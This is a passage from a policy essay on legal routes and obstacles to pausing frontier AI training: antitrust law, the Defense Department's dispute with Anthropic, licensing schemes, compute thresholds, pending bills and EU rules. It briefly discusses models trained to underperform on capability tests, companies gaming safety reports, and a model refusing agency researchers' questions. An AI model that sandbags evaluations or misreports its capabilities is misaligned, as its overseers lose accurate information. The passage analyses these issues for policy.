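The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The carmakers admitted nothing, but they had to stop agreeing to hold back pollution controls and had to license their patents on them royalty-free. The settlement set no precedent, but it shows that the government was willing to treat an agreement to delay a technology as a restraint of trade, even though the carmakers hadn't fixed any prices. The European Commission has done the same more recently, fining carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

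A supporter of an AI pause would reply that the carmakers delayed a safety device, whereas the AI companies would be delaying a hazard. That is a fair moral distinction, but it may not help much in court after *Professional Engineers*. It is also less clear than it looks, because a ban on all large training runs would stop a company from training a safer replacement for the model it already sells, as well as a more dangerous one.

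### One clause, step by step

Suppose that four frontier companies sign a document containing this clause: "No training run above X before June." X is an amount of compute.

The signatures prove the agreement, and the signatories compete with one another. The companies would first argue that the clause does not limit output, because customers don't buy training runs and the companies could still sell unlimited access to their existing models. A judge might accept that this differs from a quota on barrels of oil. But customers would lose by having to wait longer for better models, so the argument probably wouldn't end the case.

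Next, the court would consider whether the clause is "naked" or "ancillary". An ancillary restraint is one that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. Our clause serves no joint project, but the companies could attach it to one by agreeing to build a shared security test and to start no large run until the test is ready in June. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed joint safety protocols that happened to cause delay. Even with a shared test, a judge could ask why the companies need a common start date if each could run the test whenever it was ready.

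If a court did not treat the clause as illegal per se, the plaintiff would have to show that it harmed competition, which shouldn't be difficult when the signatories include most frontier AI companies. The companies would then have to show that the clause also benefits competition. They might argue that people will buy more AI if they trust it, but they could not argue that racing is too dangerous, because *Professional Engineers* rules that out. Even if they showed a benefit, the plaintiff could win by showing that a less restrictive measure would bring the same benefit, such as outside evaluators or a pause that begins only when a model fails a test.

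Rewriting the clause can lower the risk, but it usually weakens the pause. If each company published its own X and its own date, there might be no agreement, and nothing to stop a company from changing its mind. Felstead finds the single-auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme more defensible if each company contracts separately with the auditor, though one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. He calls the central difficulty a "quagmire" because a plaintiff could prove an illegal agreement using the same features that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating.

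A company that loses an antitrust suit pays triple the damage it caused, and each participant in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount. A violation can also be a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, although prosecutors usually keep criminal charges for clear-cut offenses such as price fixing. Few company lawyers would risk these penalties in a test case, even one they expected to win.

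### Ways to get legal cover

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to reassure companies that wanted to do research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993. Now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, it requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members who notify the government within 90 days of signing also face single rather than triple damages. Holland & Knight describe the Act's protection as only partial. It would suit a shared laboratory for testing models, but it would give our pause clause almost no protection, because the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless they need the restriction to protect the venture's own secrets.

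Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement covers threat signatures and defensive measures, but our clause is about the timing of research.

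A favorable letter would probably end the risk of a federal prosecution and might influence a judge. It wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the Department could later reverse its position. Companies also have little general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

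The strongest antitrust protection in existing law for an agreement among companies is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, officials can bring competitors together to write a "voluntary agreement". Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve its purpose. Participants then have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones, for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let rival suppliers coordinate the distribution of protective equipment and medicines during the pandemic.

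Our clause might qualify, because the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense, and hacking by AI agents threatens that infrastructure. An opponent could answer that governments have used section 708 to increase production and delivery, not reduce them. Because the agreement would be voluntary, section 708 would let companies pause together but would not let the government penalize those that cheat.

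A new statute could exempt our clause from antitrust law or require developers to stop at a certain threshold. An exemption would make the clause legal but leave the companies with all the difficulties of a private pact. Under a mandate, Felstead writes, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The companies can safely lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of the government since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). But they would risk antitrust liability if they stopped work together before Congress passed it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court ruled against a group of defense lawyers who had refused new cases until the city of Washington raised their fees.

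### The September dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his essay calling for pacing that the government need not join talks among the companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver for those talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

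Sacks took a third position, telling the companies in a post that Townhall reproduced that they were free to slow down but should not expect the government to suspend the antitrust laws for them. He also accused them of seeking regulatory capture, or rules that serve the industry's leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump as calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

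Much of this disagreement arises because the men had different acts in mind. Altman was talking about evaluators and safety practices, which a company can adopt alone or discuss with rivals at modest risk. Sacks was right that any company may slow down by itself. But Amodei also wanted common limits on the rate of progress, which are much closer to our clause. A waiver for "conversations" might not cover such limits, since discussing a limit is different from agreeing to one. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown.

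Antitrust officials from both parties were unenthusiastic about the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that, in his personal opinion, "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission under President Biden, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same years, argued that antitrust law doesn't forbid legitimate safety work, so no exemption is needed. According to Mondaq's article, a coordinated slowdown may raise greater concerns than the exchange of technical information that these officials find acceptable.

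Six days after Amodei's essay, with no waiver in place, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. The complaint also uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

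*Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because it allows a court to infer an agreement from an open invitation that competitors take up. But the essay fixed no amount of computation and no date, so a judge may see only executives arguing for a policy. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. If the companies signed our clause, the plaintiffs would have those facts. The government can therefore obstruct a pause by declining to protect it, even if no federal official brings a case.

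### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Governments are also customers of AI companies, and can punish a supplier for holding back. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the best available evidence of what a government may do to an AI company that insists on limits, although it was about how the military could use AI, not a pause.

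The Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, the Department asked for the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop those too, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

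Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. She found that the statute didn't apply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, and she permanently blocked the designation.

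On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the person needs no hostile motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists some of the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Henderson dissented and thought the statute did require malice.

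Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and on November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the second designation stands, and the Department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

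The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling may let the government use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. A company that joined a pause might then worry about its defense contracts. The ruling doesn't quite reach that far, because a supplier that declines to build a new model isn't obviously manipulating the old one, which would go on working as before. The money at stake is also small, since Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Department was worth up to $200 million, compared with the $81 billion it raised on the stock market. The larger threat to a pause is that the military could give the lost business to a rival that keeps training, which raises the reward for defection.

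### Orders to supply

During the February dispute, Amodei said the Department had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its two restrictions. He called this contradictory, since the government was describing Claude as both a security risk and essential to security.

The threat concerned Title I of the Act, under which the president can require companies to fill defense orders before any others and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government can more easily use this power to obtain what a company already sells than to make it invent something. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, which arguably includes a model that nobody has trained yet. An order for more inference would be easier to defend, and it wouldn't break a pause on training.

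The president could try to go further and allocate chips or data centers to a company willing to train for the military. A company that had only promised its rivals to stop training would then have to choose between that promise and a federal order. Willful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier company, and up to a year in prison, which is a serious threat to its executives. In principle, a president who wanted a pause could use the same power to allocate chips away from training. No president has used the Act in either way, and a court might well decide that Congress never meant to allow it.

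### Preemption of state laws

States can legally do some things that companies can't do for themselves. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed California to run a program that limited raisin sales, although growers would have violated the Sherman Act by agreeing on the same limits privately. Later cases also protect private companies if a state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it. California could therefore try to turn a private pause into a lawful public one. But under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), so a federal law could block that pause.

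Congress twice refused to preempt state AI laws in 2025, once by a Senate vote of 99 to 1, as Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* recounts. In December, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't cancel a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said at the time.

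Federal pressure can still lead a state to weaken its AI law. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law that required companies to assess the risks of their AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by lockestep1776, reports that Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one three weeks later. The federal intervention may have been only part of the reason, because the state had already postponed the original law twice when legislators were unhappy with it.

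In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to replace what it called "fifty discordant" state standards. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defends the proposal as generous to the states, which would keep their general laws and their control over zoning for AI infrastructure. If he is right, a state could still refuse a data center even after losing its power to regulate the models inside. Mowshowitz objects in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that the proposal would remove state laws on the most dangerous models and replace them with almost nothing. Those laws, in California and New York, require safety disclosures and incident reports rather than a pause, so overriding them would mostly deprive the public of information. A broad preemption law would be a greater obstacle to a future pause, because it could prevent any state from ordering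 or supervising one.

The administration's chances of getting such a law fell with the midterm elections. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

### The canceled order and the case for speed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at hacking for a public release. In May the White House prepared an executive order on AI safety, then canceled it hours before the signing ceremony. The order would have required little, according to Lee (2026) in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. Developers could have shared new models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and agencies would have run a clearinghouse for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order ruled out licenses, mandatory approval and penalties. Sacks raised the industry's objections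 by phone on the day of the planned signing, and Trump later defended the cancellation by saying that the order would have hindered the United States while it was ahead of China.

The administration most often gives competition with China as its reason. That is a serious argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against this order, which was voluntary and would at most have delayed some releases by three months while the companies kept training. The administration also hasn't always favored faster deployment. On April 30 it blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, the program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos to find and fix their own security flaws.

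Economic growth is a second reason a government might oppose a pause. Chilson credits Trump's policies with nearly $3 trillion of investment in AI and related technology. That figure doesn't show how much would have been invested without those policies. But investors are paying for models that don't exist yet, so a pause of uncertain length would give them a reason to delay investing.

The administration also distrusts established companies that ask for rules, and its critics on the left share some of that distrust. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture as early as October 2025. Ferguson fears that regulation would keep newcomers out while an exemption let established companies stop competing, and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, says much the same. The American Conservative adds that the proposed evaluators may be too close to the AI companies. METR's funders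 include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

These are good reasons not to let the leading companies write the terms of a pause in private, but weaker reasons to oppose a law that Congress writes in public and that applies only to the largest developers and grants no exemption. The administration rejected both the exemption and the regulation, which left each company with the option Sacks had offered in September, to slow down on its own.

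## Licenses to train and release models

A training license is official permission that a developer needs before training a model covered by the rule. A release license is permission to put a finished model into use. Under either license, a public official would decide whether a company could proceed, so rivals would not have to rely on one another's promises or sign an agreement that could violate antitrust law. The training license matters more for a pause because withholding a release doesn't stop development. At the end of 2026, no major government required one for frontier models. The proposed designs come from bills and essays and borrow heavily from aviation and nuclear power.

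### From application to appeal

Suppose Congress sets up an agency and requires developers to get its permission for large training runs. The law first has to define which models it covers. It should count all the training a model has ever had, because otherwise a developer could keep improving an old model with reinforcement learning and never apply for permission.

The developer applies for a license before the training run begins, stating how much compute it plans to use and where, who will have access to the weights, what the model will probably be able to do, and what its staff will do if the model turns out stronger than expected. Developers can forecast overall performance by training smaller versions first and extrapolating, because performance improves fairly smoothly with compute. Forecasts of particular dangerous skills are less reliable.

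The new model doesn't exist at this stage, but the agency can test the small versions and the developer's previous model. It can also require the developer to save copies of the new model at set points during the training run and hand them over, which gives officials several chances to stop the run.

The agency needs a standard for its decisions. A House discussion draft, Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by a model's anticipated benefits, so a very useful model might pass at a higher level of risk. A fixed ceiling on risk would give developers less room to argue. The law must also say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency can't hold a pause. Treating it as refusal would let the agency stop the whole industry without deciding any case, although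 American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably.

Once the run starts, inspectors check that it matches the application, for instance that the developer hasn't doubled the compute halfway through. If it doesn't match, the agency can impose a fine or suspend the license. Under S. 2938, a Senate bill that would set up a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by Congress Docket. That is $365 million a year, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market, so a company that expected to win the race might pay the minimum fine, but losing its license would hurt it far more.

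A developer that loses before the agency can appeal to a court. Under ordinary American administrative law, a judge would ask whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave sensible reasons based on the evidence, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. The most important question for a pause is whether the developer may train during the appeal. An appeal can easily take a year, which is longer than most training runs, so a developer that obtains a stay of the agency's decision could usually finish training even if it later lost the case.

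An agency with these powers could order a pause by suspending current licenses and issuing no new ones. It might not need to announce a pause, since setting a standard that no applicant can meet could have the same effect.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The simplest way to define a covered model is by the arithmetic that went into it. For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as

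C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, which adds 4.

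A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and below California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer could stay under the EU threshold by stopping at 8 trillion tokens, and would need more than 83 trillion to cross California's. The formula is only a rough guide. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters used. The formula also leaves out the compute that a model uses to generate its own practice attempts in reinforcement learning.

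A compute threshold is useful for a training license because the developer and the agency can both work out before a run whether the run will exceed it. But compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in skill, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from less compute. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, many of which were well behind the frontier a year later.

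A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't become outdated when training gets more efficient. But officials can apply it only once a model is at least partly trained. Test results also depend on who runs the test and how hard they try, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project expects that evaluators could usually detect this by training the model on the tested skill and seeing whether hidden ability emerges. Evaluators would need access to the model itself to do this, not only to its answers.

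A licensing scheme can use compute to determine who must apply and capability to determine what they may do. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed such a scheme for releases. A qualified outsider would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the tests showed unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

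### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay extends this scheme from release to training, which makes it much more relevant to a pause. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They also make serious incidents public.
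2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorized, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its internal use or its training, following clear procedures.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
4. A much more capable new model may not be used to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
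5. If a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

During the waiting period, companies could still train the next model, serve their customers and do research with older models, unless officials objected to a particular model. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor, in a passage that Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. How much the wait would slow progress depends on how often companies finish new models. If a company finishes one every four months and must wait 90 days, it could still use each new model in capabilities research for the last month before the next is ready. In the other three months, its researchers would use the previous model, which is only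 four months older.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar complaint in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. That may be too strong, since an agency could extend the wait, and the second and fifth principles would let it halt training. But his claim is fair if officials use only the default. The wait also applies only to models with much higher capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

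The fifth principle comes closest to a power to pause. Amodei rejects a pause, but an agency could impose one by setting the required safety standards higher than any company could meet. Whether it did so would depend on who wrote the standards, and his outline leaves that to legislators.

The principles also depend heavily on companies reporting honestly. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one for its own decisions. He adds that companies have not given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An agency that could compel access would solve that problem, but it wouldn't stop companies from gaming their reports.

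Anthropic's lobbying also raises doubts about its commitment to its own proposal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but notes, according to Common Dreams, that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. It could not support a precautionary pause, which would have to begin before the harm was imminent. This lobbying is evidence of what Anthropic will fight for in Congress, but it doesn't affect whether the five principles are good policy.

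### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause first and licenses afterwards. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training our model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore be illegal, while training it on 8 trillion would be legal.

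Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to file plans with the department before development and get its final approval before public release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) adds that they would need a federal charter and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. The charter would serve as a training license for the whole company. A company that broke the rules could lose it and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Unlike a daily fine, these penalties would probably deter even a company that expected to win the race.

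A separate, permanent ban would apply to superintelligence, a term whose definition changed in September. The summary that Sanders and Casar published as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which arguably describes chatbots already on sale. By the time they unveiled the bill, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across "most domains" or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new definition is narrower but still gives a court few measurable criteria.

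The pause on development would leave existing services running, and Casar says that nobody would lose ChatGPT. But the bill also bans what it calls precursor characteristics, including a system's ability to help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Language models can already produce deceptive text, so the ban would cover products now in use if officials read it literally. Whether it did would depend largely on how the department defined deception.

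The bill also leaves the length of the pause to whoever sets up the department. According to Scripps News, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them with people who would adopt lenient rules. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a minimum length and requiring a congressional vote to end the pause.

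The bill was still in committee after the November elections and will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would do less. It would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Another bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. That would help enforce an order to stop, but someone else would still need the authority to issue one.

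### The AI Futures Project's options

AI Futures Project proposes regulating how companies use their computers, whereas Amodei and the two lawmakers start from particular models. Its four options would take effect in order from simplest to hardest, except that the government would choose between the second and the third.

| Rule | What it would stop | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to external inference, meaning service to outside customers | All frontier training and all in-house experiments on AI | Existing chatbots and other services |
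| At least, say, 70 percent of compute goes to external inference and 25 percent to published safety research | Most research on capabilities | Capabilities research on the remaining 5 percent |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | The newest models' contribution to their successors | Training at any scale, by people and older models |
| Each company stays below a maximum level of risk, as outside assessors estimate it | Work that would push a company above the limit | Anything the assessors consider safe enough, including training |

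The first option is a full pause. It is easier to check than a rule about dangerous models because auditors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of any experiment. Only computers serving customers could run, and the rest, which could be a large number, would have to stand idle. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, a company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, so it would have to find five times as much demand or switch machines off. It would presumably cut prices first, which would make the pause more popular with users than with shareholders.

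Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause. They might generate large amounts of training data before the pause began, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. They might also have a friendly outside firm buy access to their models, use them to generate training data, and sell the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

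The second option allows research but is meant to make secret progress unprofitable. Regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, since many projects contribute to both. Auditors would instead check that a company had published the results and most of the code from its safety share. A company that hid capabilities work in that share would pay for it and then have to give it to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the project would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it if the results were good.

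The nine-month rule is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. A company that finishes a new model every four months would have to do its AI research with a model two or three generations old. The public might even be able to use a model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, whereas researchers now get it first.

For the fourth option, AI Futures Project suggests a limit of about 1 percent existential risk per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. The FAA's standard for aircraft is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A limit that strict would amount to an indefinite pause, because nobody could show that a frontier model met it. The 1 percent figure rests on the project's own rough estimates of how dangerous AI is and how soon China might catch up. Assessors would struggle to show that a company was at 1.2 percent rather than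 0.8, so a company that lost its right to train on those grounds would have strong grounds for appeal.

### What officials can order under existing law

No American statute lets an agency order a general stop to training, and this is a common objection to plans like these. AI Futures Project writes that the government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation", but concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. Its claim is much more convincing on practical grounds than on legal ones.

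Some agencies can affect AI development but not control it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has made companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. But it has to show that a practice harms consumers, which is difficult for a model that no consumer has used. The Commerce Department can restrict the export of a model's weights. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required a license to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, unless that person has permanent residence. A new rule on weights could therefore disrupt companies that employ many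 foreign researchers, but it wouldn't prohibit them from training models with the rest of their staff.

The June executive order is weaker than any of these because participation is voluntary. Weeks after canceling the planned signing in May, Trump approved a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The administration's April block on expanding Project Glasswing had more force, but it limited who could use Mythos, a finished model, and did not restrict what Anthropic could train next.

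The major questions doctrine makes it unlikely that officials could use an older, broader statute to pause AI training. The doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to hold that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a vaguely worded section of the Clean Air Act to move power companies away from coal. Investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI training, so a halt would almost certainly count as a major question.

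The doctrine is no obstacle to a new statute if Congress writes it plainly. A law that expressly lets the agency prohibit training above a threshold, and change that threshold, would be much safer than one directing the agency to "promote safe AI". Developers might still bring other challenges, such as arguing that a release license restrains speech before publication. A federal appeals court in California accepted that argument about encryption software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but later withdrew the ruling. A license to run a very large computation seems less exposed to this argument than a license to publish its result.

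### Emergency powers

A president who wanted to stop training before Congress acted could declare a national emergency. The declaration would make emergency powers in other statutes available, but it would not give the president a general power to command companies. The broadest of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, when the threat comes largely from abroad. It might reach a data center that a foreign investor partly owns. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company that trains on its own chips in Texas and is itself the source of the danger. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president could not use it to impose tariffs.

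The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a state or threat of war. A government lawyer could argue that a data center is such a facility, but that would be a bold reading of a law Congress wrote with telephone and telegraph networks in mind. The Defense Production Act is also poorly suited to stopping an industry.

Presidents have also claimed emergency powers that no statute gave them. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power, and the mills went back to their owners. The ruling is a strong precedent against a presidential order to halt AI training. But the government held the mills for almost eight weeks before the ruling. A president could perhaps impose a pause of similar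 length before losing in court, particularly if some of the companies wanted to stop and didn't sue. That would be enough time to repair a security failure, but not enough for the pause of several years that Lifland thinks necessary. The president in office in 2026 doesn't want to impose one.

### The EU's power and the state laws

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating releases. A developer whose model crosses, or will cross, 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the company to restrict, withdraw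 or recall the model. Forkast (2026) reports that the Commission has used Article 91 of the AI Act to request information from more than 30 AI companies.

The notification rule lets the Commission learn of a training run while it is still in progress, but the developer doesn't need a license that the Commission could refuse. Suppose our developer trains its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model in Texas and the Commission finds the safeguards inadequate. The Commission can keep the model out of Europe, but the developer can still sell it in America and Asia, and its researchers can still use it. Because Europe is a large market, the threat of losing sales there might persuade the developer to add safeguards. It is unlikely to persuade the developer to stop training, and it matters less the more the developer values the model for its own research.

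American states get more information about what companies do internally but have less power to stop them. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives the state no power to block training or release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on disclosure and incident reports. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported both laws, along with one in Illinois, because he thought at the time that too little was known about the risks to justify stricter rules.

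California came close to regulating the training of models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The state attorney general could have sued to stop violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even SB 1047 would have let developers judge for themselves whether they were ready to train, so it was closer to a mandatory checklist than a license.

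### American nuclear reactors after 1979

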